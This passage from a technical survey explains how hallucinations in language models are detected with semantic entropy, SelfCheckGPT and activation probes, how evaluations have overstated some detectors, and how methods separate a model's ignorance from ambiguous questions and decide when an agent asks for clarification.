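Kuhn and colleagues called their solution semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). Their version has four steps.

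1. The program samples ten answers to the question at temperature 1. It also draws one answer at temperature 0.1, which stands for the model's best answer and is the one the researchers mark.
2. A second model sorts the ten answers into groups by checking entailment, which means that one statement must be true if the other is. Two answers share a group only if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Lyon" entails "somewhere in France", for instance, but the reverse does not hold, so they go into separate groups.
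3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to one. This gives a probability p(c) for each meaning c.
4. The semantic entropy is H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the groups.

The 2023 version differed in the last step. It took an unweighted average of −log p(c) over the groups, so a rare meaning counted as much as a common one.

When a provider does not reveal token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues replace p(c) with the share of samples that fall into group c. This variant, called discrete semantic entropy, performed about as well in their tests.

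### From ten answers to a decision

Suppose someone asks where a minor painter died, and the model answers ten times. Five answers mean Lyon, three mean Marseille and two mean Geneva. By the counting method, the entropy is

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03 nats

If nine of ten sampled answers mean Lyon and one means Marseille, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.230 ≈ 0.33 nats. The entropy can range from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning.

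The system can compare this number with a threshold to decide whether to answer. With a threshold of 0.6, it would abstain in the first case and answer "Lyon" in the second.

| How ten answers divide | Entropy (nats) | Decision at a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Answer |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | Answer |
| 8, 2 | 0.50 | Answer |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | Abstain |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | Abstain |
| 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | Abstain |

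Computing the entropy requires no labelled data, but setting a threshold for a particular error rate does, because entropy only ranks answers. Lower entropy does not always mean that the leading answer is more common. Ten samples split evenly between two answers have lower entropy than ten in which seven give the same answer and the other three each give a different one. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the leading answer could use its share of the samples instead, as Nakkiran and colleagues did.

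### The first experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of base models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about as many questions from CoQA, which come with a passage to read. AUROC here is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a random right one. With the largest model, the entropy of meanings had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than the entropy of wordings and much better than P(True). The comparison was a little unfair to P(True), because the researchers could fit only ten worked examples into the prompt, while Kadavath and colleagues had used twenty.

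On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers to a question had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. The number of meanings alone predicted whether the model was right with an AUROC of 0.79. A sampling temperature of 0.5 gave the best balance between varied answers and accurate ones.

The broader *Nature* study tested six chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, real Google queries and school maths problems. The researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for the entropy of wordings.

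A simplified version of P(IK) scored 0.687 and did even worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset. Semantic entropy has no trained classifier to fail this way, so it comes closer to meeting MIRI's requirement on distribution shift, though its threshold may still need adjusting.

Longer texts need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ just by covering different parts of the person's life. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, then split the biographies into 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the average entropy over its questions, with the original claim included among the answers. This score identified false claims better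 than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's errors came from questions that didn't target the claim well.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only one type of hallucination, which they call confabulation, where the answer is wrong and changes arbitrarily with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might give the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, on one run and G12D on the next. Entropy can also be high because the question is ambiguous, as when it asks for the density of mercury.

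### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy of those answers is zero and the system does not flag the error. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures happen when a system is confidently and systematically wrong.

Sometimes all the samples give the same wrong answer just because there are too few of them. If a model puts 90% of its probability on one wrong answer, ten samples will all repeat it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and five samples will do so 59% of the time. If the model puts 99% on the wrong answer, even ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time, and finding a different answer will usually take many more.

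Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions written from Wikipedia passages. For about 12% of the model's hallucinations, all ten sampled answers were identical. Li, Dai and Li point out that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when they are uncertain. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that preference training had made a model's probabilities too extreme.

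To fix this, they fine-tuned models on correct answers that each appeared in several wordings. When the model knew the answer, this mostly changed only the phrasing, but when it was hallucinating, the added variety also produced different meanings, which raised the entropy. The best version of the training raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA from 0.732 to 0.839. Ordinary fine-tuning, with one wording per answer, raised it to 0.803, so only about a third of the gain came from the variety.

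*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) steers sampling towards answers with different meanings, without changing the model. This method cannot help much when the model gives little probability to any answer other than its wrong one.

### Errors in grouping

The entropy is reliable only if the answers are grouped correctly. Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues describe a typical error, in which a model was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The year does not entail the full date, so the program put the answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. The program applied the entailment rule as designed, but a person who asked this question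 would probably have accepted either answer.

Refusals need separate treatment because a model that says "I don't know" ten times has given one consistent answer, so the entropy of its answers is zero. In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

Grouping can also fail by merging answers that differ. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven question datasets. Depending on the dataset, the sampled answers formed a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions on which a model hallucinated. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

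These figures do not show that newer models repeat their errors, because the method can count different answers as the same. Instead of testing for entailment, Pawar and colleagues converted each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and merged answers whose embeddings were similar enough. Two financial summaries that differ in one company name or one amount can easily be merged this way, and the 99% figure comes from financial texts with easily confused names.

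### Degrees of similarity

Several newer methods avoid sorting answers into groups and use the degree of similarity between them. One of these, von Neumann entropy, starts from a square table of the similarities between every pair of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program divides the table by the number of answers and computes its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that sum to one and take the place of the group probabilities:

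H = −Σ λ log λ

If answers have similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the samples, and their entropy equals discrete semantic entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. At s = 0.9 they are 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.20 nats. A method with fixed groups would give 0 nats if it put the two answers in the same group and 0.69 if it separated them.

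Pawar and colleagues computed this from the same embeddings they had used for grouping. With GPT-5.4, the AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.75 on the financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on reading handwritten cheques. So the samples differed in informative ways that the grouping had discarded. The gains were small or absent on the other five datasets.

Kernel language entropy also works from graded similarities. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy relies on how close each answer is to the answers most like it. Other corrections keep the groups but estimate how many meanings the sample missed, for example from the number of groups with only one answer. These corrections made almost no difference with GPT-5.4, presumably because a sample with only one group provides little evidence of missing meanings.

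### Adding token probabilities

Even when all the samples have the same meaning, the model may have been uncertain about some of the words. Pawar and colleagues combined the average uncertainty over tokens with the variation in confidence between samples, a score they call TopK. Among questions whose samples all had the same meaning, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven datasets. But 21% to 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had a lower score than the typical correct answer, so neither the agreement between samples nor the TopK score identified them as errors.

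Classifiers trained on both kinds of signal gave the best result in nearly half of the comparisons across models and datasets, but they need labelled examples, which semantic entropy was meant to avoid. With GPT-5.4, the TopK score, which needs no training, was best on three datasets, even though the provider returned only one candidate per token and the method normally uses five. The datasets had only 30 to 200 questions each, and on every one the best method's margin of error overlapped with that of at least one other method.

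### SelfCheckGPT and cheaper probes

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, also samples several answers but compares them with one main answer. One version uses an entailment model to check whether the samples contradict the main answer. Another uses word embeddings to measure how much their meanings overlap. A third, described in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026), builds a simple word-frequency model from the samples and calculates how probable the main answer is under it. SelfCheckGPT therefore scores a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy scores the question. If nine samples say Lyon and the answer shown to the user says Marseille, semantic entropy is low but SelfCheckGPT can still flag the answer.

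Both methods multiply the computation needed to answer a question. With ten samples, the model generates ten more answers, and if all of them differ in meaning, the program has to compare 45 pairs. A small model can make the comparisons with little computation, but generating the samples takes much more. Yarin Gal, the *Nature* study's senior author, called the computation "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, according to the University of Oxford. That seems fair for a medical question, but less so for every message in a chat service.

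Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, require repeated sampling only during training. The builder samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains a probe to predict it from the model's activations on a single answer. Training requires no answer key because the labels measure how much the model's own answers vary in meaning. Using the probe adds very little computation to generating one answer, but it requires access to the model's activations.

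### Detectors that looked better than they were

To score a detector, researchers first have to label each answer right or wrong. Many studies did this with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3. A long answer shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference, so this rule marks long answers as wrong even when they are correct. A detector that only responds to length then appears to detect errors.

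*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated such evaluations on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with GPT-4o-mini judging correctness. People checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the old and new labels conflicted, and agreed far more with the new ones. Under the new labels, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigns to its own wording, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on real Google queries. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the new score, but the drop is 31% relative to the old score.

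Semantic entropy was the most stable detector. Its average over three datasets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly, from 0.751 to 0.760, for Llama. But wrong answers tend to be longer, and when the models saw five example answers first, the average length of the samples alone scored 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, not far below semantic entropy at 0.773 and 0.732. A detector needs to beat length by a clear margin to justify the extra computation.

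The criticism applies more to Kuhn and colleagues, who used the ROUGE rule, than to the main results in *Nature*. For those, GPT-4 marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgments.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a different flaw in four of the six datasets they examined. These four supply ready-made right and wrong answers, which often differ in wording. On one of them, HaluEval, a program that compared only the texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. When the researchers retested a probe of their own on freely generated answers to the HaluEval questions, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

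### How semantic entropy ranks in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for every detector. The table gives the average AUROC on eight question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is a probe trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
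| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| P(True) | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy ranks last or nearly last on all four models. It clearly outperformed P(True) in 2024, but here it does worse than P(True) every time. On maths problems, its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.51, which is about chance.

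The set-up may be part of the explanation. Li, Fang and colleagues drew five samples instead of ten, and their average includes multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage. *The Illusion of Progress* tested the same Llama-3.1-8B with ten samples on open questions without passages, and semantic entropy scored 0.760 against 0.725 for perplexity. The method should probably rank higher than it does in the table on the kind of question it was designed for. But its rank depends so much on the set-up that it is hard to recommend without testing it on the questions it will be used for.

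The probes trained to predict semantic entropy did better than the sampled measure on three of the four models, probably because five samples give a noisy estimate for any one question and training over many questions averages out the noise. The probes may also detect the general difficulty of a question, as P(IK) seems to.

*PARALLAX* reports weaker results for semantic entropy probes, which scored between 0.49 and 0.67 across the six datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. The low scores on datasets with ready-made answers mean little, because the spread of a model's own answers depends on the question and not on the answer being judged, so it cannot separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. HaluBench, which does not pair right and wrong answers in this way, is more informative. The probes scored 0.67 there and SelfCheckGPT 0.54, while SAPLMA reached 0.91. The program that compared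 only texts scored 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results, so wording may account for some of SAPLMA's lead. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, nearly every detector, including SAPLMA, scored close to chance.

Other comparisons favour methods that read the model's internal state. Datta and colleagues found that classifiers trained on activations beat both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a small test of models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, found that semantic entropy gave correct answers higher risk scores than wrong ones.

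*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that training a detector only on correct statements is equivalent to identifying a language from example sentences, which is impossible in most cases of interest. Reliable detection becomes possible in principle if the training data also includes labelled errors. Comparing sampled answers requires no labels because it assumes that a model's wrong answers vary in meaning and its correct answers agree, so it fails where that assumption is false.

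A probe trained on labeled answers can fail on new kinds of questions, a weakness Farquhar and colleagues set out to avoid. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their supervised probe on RAGTruth and tested it on HaluBench, it scored 0.31, worse than guessing. Training a probe is the better choice for a builder with plenty of labeled answers to the kind of question users will ask. If the questions keep changing, or the provider reveals only text, sampling is still worth the extra computation, preferably with graded similarities instead of fixed groups.

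## Telling an ignorant model from an ambiguous question

Suppose a model answers "How dense is mercury?" ten times, giving the metal's density five times and the planet's five times. It also gives two different years, five times each, when asked what year a certain village school opened. The semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases. But the model knows both densities and only needs to ask which mercury the user means. It doesn't know what year the school opened, so it should say so or search the school's records.

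A cleverer formula applied to the same answers would not help. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, proved that nothing computed from a model's answer probabilities alone can separate ignorance from ambiguity. They write p for the model's probabilities over K possible answers and p* for the true distribution, which may be spread over several right answers. Ignorance is the gap between the two:

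KL(p*‖p) = Σ p*(y) log [p*(y) / p(y)]

A model's distribution p over K possible answers doesn't determine how ignorant the model is. The true distribution might be exactly p, in which case the model's ignorance is zero. Or the only right answer might be the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability. That probability is at most 1/K, so the ignorance is at least log K. For example, if the model assigns equal probability to two answers, its ignorance could be 0 or 0.69 nats, and its answers would look the same.

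A system therefore has to change the prompt and see how the answers change. It can clarify the question or show the model one of its own answers.

### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, change the question. Their method has three steps.

1. A language model writes several clarifications, each of which settles what the question leaves open. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that the country is the US.
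2. The model under test answers the question several times with each clarification added, and a program groups the answers by meaning.
3. The program averages the answer distributions over the clarifications, computes the entropy of the average and splits it into two parts.

The split is

H(Y|x) = I(Y;C|x) + E[H(Y|x,C)]

where x is the question, Y the answer and C a clarification drawn given x. The last term is the average entropy that remains after a clarification, and it stands for the model's ignorance. The term I(Y;C|x), called mutual information, is the amount by which a clarification reduces the entropy on average. It stands for the ambiguity of the request.

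The table shows three cases with two equally likely readings and two possible answers, A and B. The total is 0.69 nats each time.

| Chance of A under reading 1 | Chance of A under reading 2 | Ambiguity (nats) | Ignorance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The mercury question belongs in the top row because each reading of it leads to a single answer. The answers to the school question stay split however someone rewords it, so it belongs in the middle row.

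A model can have an ignorance term of zero and still be wrong, if it firmly gives a wrong density for each interpretation of the question. The term can also be too high. To treat it as ignorance, Hou and colleagues assume that the request's ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that more knowledge would not remove. But if a user asks for any one princess in *Frozen*, both Elsa and Anna are right and there is nothing to clarify, so the formula counts the spread between the two answers as ignorance.

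Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 with 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real Google queries with the ambiguous ones labeled. They measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a random ambiguous question scores higher than a random clear one. The ambiguity term's AUROC was 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model directly. On instructions the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, its AUROC was 0.813, compared with 0.660 for semantic entropy.

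The scores rose to 0.898 and 0.967 when the datasets' own clarifications replaced the generated ones, so the method's main weakness is generating the possible readings. AmbigQA notes that many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. A model without knowledge of the British version of *The Office* will miss the ambiguity in "When did *The Office* end?" Because recognizing an ambiguity takes knowledge, there is a limit to how cleanly any method can separate ambiguity from ignorance.

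### Counting readings instead of answers

Ignorance can also distort the ambiguity term after the clarifications are written. Suppose a model has learned only the metal's density and gives 13.5 for the planet too. Its answers agree under both readings, so the ambiguity term is zero. Conversely, if two clarifications express the same reading in different words and a model unsure of the answer responds to them differently, the term is positive even though the question has only one reading.

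Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, call both errors epistemic leakage. They also prove that if each reading leads to a single, distinct answer, the ambiguity term equals the entropy of the readings, so generating the answers adds nothing. In their alternative, a model lists clarifications without answering the question, a program groups those that mean the same, and the score is the entropy over the groups. The model can also estimate how likely each reading is. For instance, "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" is more likely to refer to American money than to Canadian or Australian money.

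This approach had an average AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for methods that compare answers, across three datasets: AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions about images, and a set of ambiguous database requests. It also used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. The gain in AUROC is small and neither score is good, so the lower token use is the better reason to choose this approach.

Answers do show whether the ambiguity matters. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may refer to the highest occupied floor or the highest tip, and the same building may be the tallest by both measures. Nahum and colleagues still count this as ambiguity because a later question could depend on the difference. But asking the user to clarify would annoy them needlessly, and MIRI's goal was a system that asks sparingly. A reasonable compromise would be to list the readings first, which takes little computation,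 and compare answers only when there is more than one reading.

### Showing the model its own answer

Yadkori and colleagues proposed a different test in 2024, called iterative prompting. It leaves the question as it is and adds one of the model's own answers to the prompt. If the model has learned that a question has two right answers, adding one of them should not change its probabilities much. A model that is guessing has little knowledge to outweigh the answer in the prompt, so it tends to repeat that answer.

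*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer programs and describes the steps. The model produces several responses, and the program appends a response to the original prompt and asks for more. It then groups the responses by meaning and computes the mutual information between the earlier and later ones:

I = Σ μ(a) μ(b|a) log [μ(b|a) / μ(b)]

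Here μ(a) is the probability that the model's first answer is a, μ(b|a) is the probability that it answers b after being given a, and μ(b) is the average of μ(b|a) over the first answers. Suppose two answers are equally likely. I is 0 if each still has a probability of 50% after the model is given one of them. I is 0.69 nats if the model always repeats the answer it was given, and 0.19 nats if it repeats that answer 80% of the time.

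These are the same numbers as in the clarification table, but they have the opposite meaning. An answer that depends on a clarification indicates an ambiguous question, but here the answers depend on a previous answer, which indicates an ignorant model.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related test on single tokens. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many. For each likely next token, the test builds a prompt from the text, the token, a separator and the text again, then measures the entropy of the model's next prediction. Low entropy suggests that the model is copying the token, and therefore that it did not know the correct continuation.

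To check this, the researchers needed to know which tokens were predictable, so they used a larger model as the standard. If LLaMA 65B was confident about a token and LLaMA 7B was not, they attributed the smaller model's uncertainty to ignorance. The copying test did better than chance. Probes trained on the smaller model's activations did much better, with an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia text and above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code. The researchers also trained separate probes on tokens where the smaller model's entropy was about the same, so the probes could not succeed just by measuring its uncertainty. The standard is imperfect because the larger model can also be ignorant. These probe results also come from an easier version of the task that leaves out borderline tokens.

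A model may also copy an answer because it tends to rely on what its prompt says. For a similar reason, Tomov and colleagues consider the assumptions behind iterative prompting unrealistic, citing research on what models do when the prompt contradicts what they have learned. Kadavath and colleagues found that even wrong hints raised a model's estimate of its own knowledge, which also suggests this tendency.

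### Scores on questions with several right answers

Most tests of uncertainty scores use questions with one right answer, and Tomov and colleagues explain why the scores do well on them. For these questions, a model's ignorance is −log of the probability it assigns to the right answer. If the model splits its probability evenly between two answers, its ignorance is at least 0.69 nats whichever is right, so high entropy always means ignorance. A model with low entropy can still be confidently wrong, but a well-trained model makes few such errors. Neither argument holds when several answers may be right.

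To measure the effect, Tomov and colleagues needed the true distribution of answers for questions that have several. They estimated it by counting how often each answer appears in English Wikipedia together with the question's key words, and used a second model to check that the passages stated the fact. For the *Frozen* question, they found 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, or 67% and 33%. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a set of questions with several right answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

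They then tested base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the chance that each score correctly ranks two questions by the model's ignorance, as a range across these six models. The score in the last row is how much three different models disagree.

| Score | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
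| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement between models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every score's performance fell towards chance, including that of iterative prompting, which was designed for questions with several answers. Many scores tended to rank the most ambiguous questions in reverse order.

The proof that answer probabilities are not enough is sound, but these measurements depend on a questionable standard, which counts a model as ignorant if its answers do not match the proportions in Wikipedia. A model that names Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% is never wrong, yet its measured ignorance is 0.89 nats. A model that gives the only right answer to a trivia question a 50% chance scores lower, at 0.69 nats. Tomov and colleagues found similar proportions in other large collections of text,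 but that does not show that a good model should answer in those proportions. Some of the drop in the table probably comes from failing to predict mismatches with Wikipedia rather than wrong answers.

Their study also covers questions that a clarification would not settle. When someone asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, several drugs are plausible and the user does not have a particular one in mind. The model should then give the several answers rather than abstain or ask what the user meant.

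Ambiguous requests may affect the scores less. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced the question set, found that scores dropped much more on questions with several right answers than on AmbigQA's ambiguous ones. It explains that most ambiguous questions are worded as if they had a single answer. A model can choose the same reading in every sample, which keeps the entropy low. This would be fine for detecting ignorance, but it hides the ambiguity. It may be why semantic entropy did so badly at finding ambiguous questions in Hou and colleagues' test.

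### Separate numbers for an agent

An agent would have to repeat this sampling at every step of its task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* replaces the sampling with an instruction. At each step, the agent rates its request uncertainty as 0 if the user's goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. It then chooses an action and states its confidence that the action will help. If the request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask for clarification.

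The researcher tested this on simulated online shopping and household chores, and made about half of the tasks incomplete. For shopping, he removed details such as "black" or "leather" from the request. For chores, he removed either the object or the place to put it, leaving requests like "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full request and continued.

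He compared the method with two simpler prompts, in which the agent could also ask but stated only its confidence in the action. In one of them, the agent could see its earlier confidence statements. The table shows averages over five models: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent was right to ask or not to ask. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of the tasks the agent asked about that were incomplete) and R is recall (the share of incomplete tasks it asked about). If exactly half the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets the scores in the last row.

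| What the agent states | F1, shopping | Accuracy, shopping | F1, chores | Accuracy, chores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| Confidence, kept in view | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Confidence and request uncertainty | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| (Always asks) | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Separate numbers clearly helped, but on the shopping tasks the agents still did no better than chance at deciding when to ask, and their F1 scores were lower than that of an agent that always asks. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, and 73% of the requests it asked about were complete. It did better on the chores, where 94% of the tasks it asked about were incomplete, though it still didn't ask about half of the incomplete ones.

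The best threshold also varied between models. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the chores improved DeepSeek's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07.

The extra instructions may make agents complete fewer tasks. Across all five models and five sets of tasks, agents completed 28.6% of tasks when they stated only their confidence and 27.0% when they also stated their request uncertainty. The study attributes this to "capability dilution", meaning that the agent reasons about whether the request is complete instead of how to do the task. A difference this small could be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's success rate on one set of realistic website tasks fell from 32.1% to 19.2%.

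### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers disagree about whether dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric makes sense for a system that can hold a conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that it does not, because the label can change during the conversation. The uncertainty becomes aleatoric when the system stops asking questions, and epistemic again if the system thinks of another.

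Kirchhof and colleagues also cite evidence that estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty can be nearly identical. In tests on image classifiers, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.999, so a score meant for one kind worked about as well for the other. They recommend starting from the practical task, such as deciding when to abstain, and using whichever scores help with it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for a new framework for interactive agents, because most research still concerns single questions and answers.

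The division is most clearly worth keeping in training. A developer who can collect only a few new labels should choose examples where the model lacks knowledge, not ones where the data are noisy, and Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful for this. The correlations are also weaker evidence against methods built for language models, because they come from comparing several versions of a classifier. When Hou and colleagues tried an approximation of that approach on GPT-3.5, it was barely better than chance at finding ambiguous questions.

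*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty but draws the line differently. It defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment can reduce, where an experiment may be a question to the user, a search or a different prompt. A coin toss is aleatoric to most people but largely epistemic to someone who could measure the coin's exact motion. By this definition, Hou and colleagues mislabel their ambiguity term as aleatoric, which means irreducible, because they propose to reduce it by asking the user.

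Hou and colleagues meant that the model cannot reduce uncertainty from ambiguity by learning more, which is also true. The two groups use the same formula and differ only in whether they allow the model or the conversation to change. The source of the uncertainty matters more than its name, because the source determines the remedy. An agent working overnight with nobody to ask cannot resolve ambiguity in its instructions, so it can only state its assumptions or wait. When the user is available, the same term in the formula estimates how much an answer from them would help, but not whether it is worth interrupting them.

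Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to list the possible sources of uncertainty before the system can measure them. This is a serious limitation for the problem MIRI described, since the builders of the tank classifier would be unlikely to have listed the weather. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reply that a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so it treats an unforeseen possibility as rare rather than impossible. But a sample of ten clarifications will seldom include a reading that the model considers very unlikely.

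## Deciding when to ask the user a question

A system can ask about a second reading only if it has found one, and people often miss second readings too. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. When workers found several answers, they reworded the question to fit each one, changing as little as possible. For example, "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" became separate questions about two American football players, Clay Matthews Jr., with 69.5 sacks, and Clay Matthews III, with 91.5.

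Two workers independently searched for answers to each of about 4,000 questions reserved for evaluation, and a third reviewed what they found. The two workers' lists often differed, with an F1 of only 61% when the researchers scored one against the other. After review, more than half of these questions had several answers. The share was lower, at 47%, in the training set, where one worker researched each question without review, presumably because a single worker misses more answers. In a sample of 100 questions, 39% didn't specify which event the user meant, such as a television couple's informal wedding or their legal one. Another 27% left a property unclear, such as whether an episode count includes specials, and 23% didn't specify which person or thing the user meant.

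Min and colleagues then had models do the same task, returning every reading with its answer. The best system's answers had an F1 of 26% on the ambiguous test questions. It usually gave too few answers, often only one. A simpler system that looked for ambiguity in the question alone, without reading Wikipedia, classified 67% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for giving every question the same label. Its rewordings could also be absurd, such as a question about where *Snow White and the Huntsman*, a single film, was filmed during the first season.

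### From listing the readings to asking

*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking users what they meant, because a list of every interpretation is awkward on a small screen and worse when a device reads it aloud. Its dataset, CAmbigNQ, adds a clarifying question to 5,653 of AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. For "When did the £20 note come out?", the clarifying question is "Which series: F, E variant, or E?" A language model drafted the clarifying questions, and human editors had to change 72% of the drafts.

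To clarify a request, a system has to detect the ambiguity, write a useful question and use the reply. Lee and colleagues trained small models for each of these three steps and measured them separately.

- Detection had an F1 of 61.3%.
- The clarifying questions offered two options on average, while the human-edited ones offered more than three. The options had an F1 of 25.1%.
- The answers given after the user's reply had an F1 of 40.5%. Even with the human-edited questions this rose only to 55.8%, partly because the model often gave the same answer whichever option the user chose.

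When the researchers ran all three steps in sequence, the best F1 was 27.3%.

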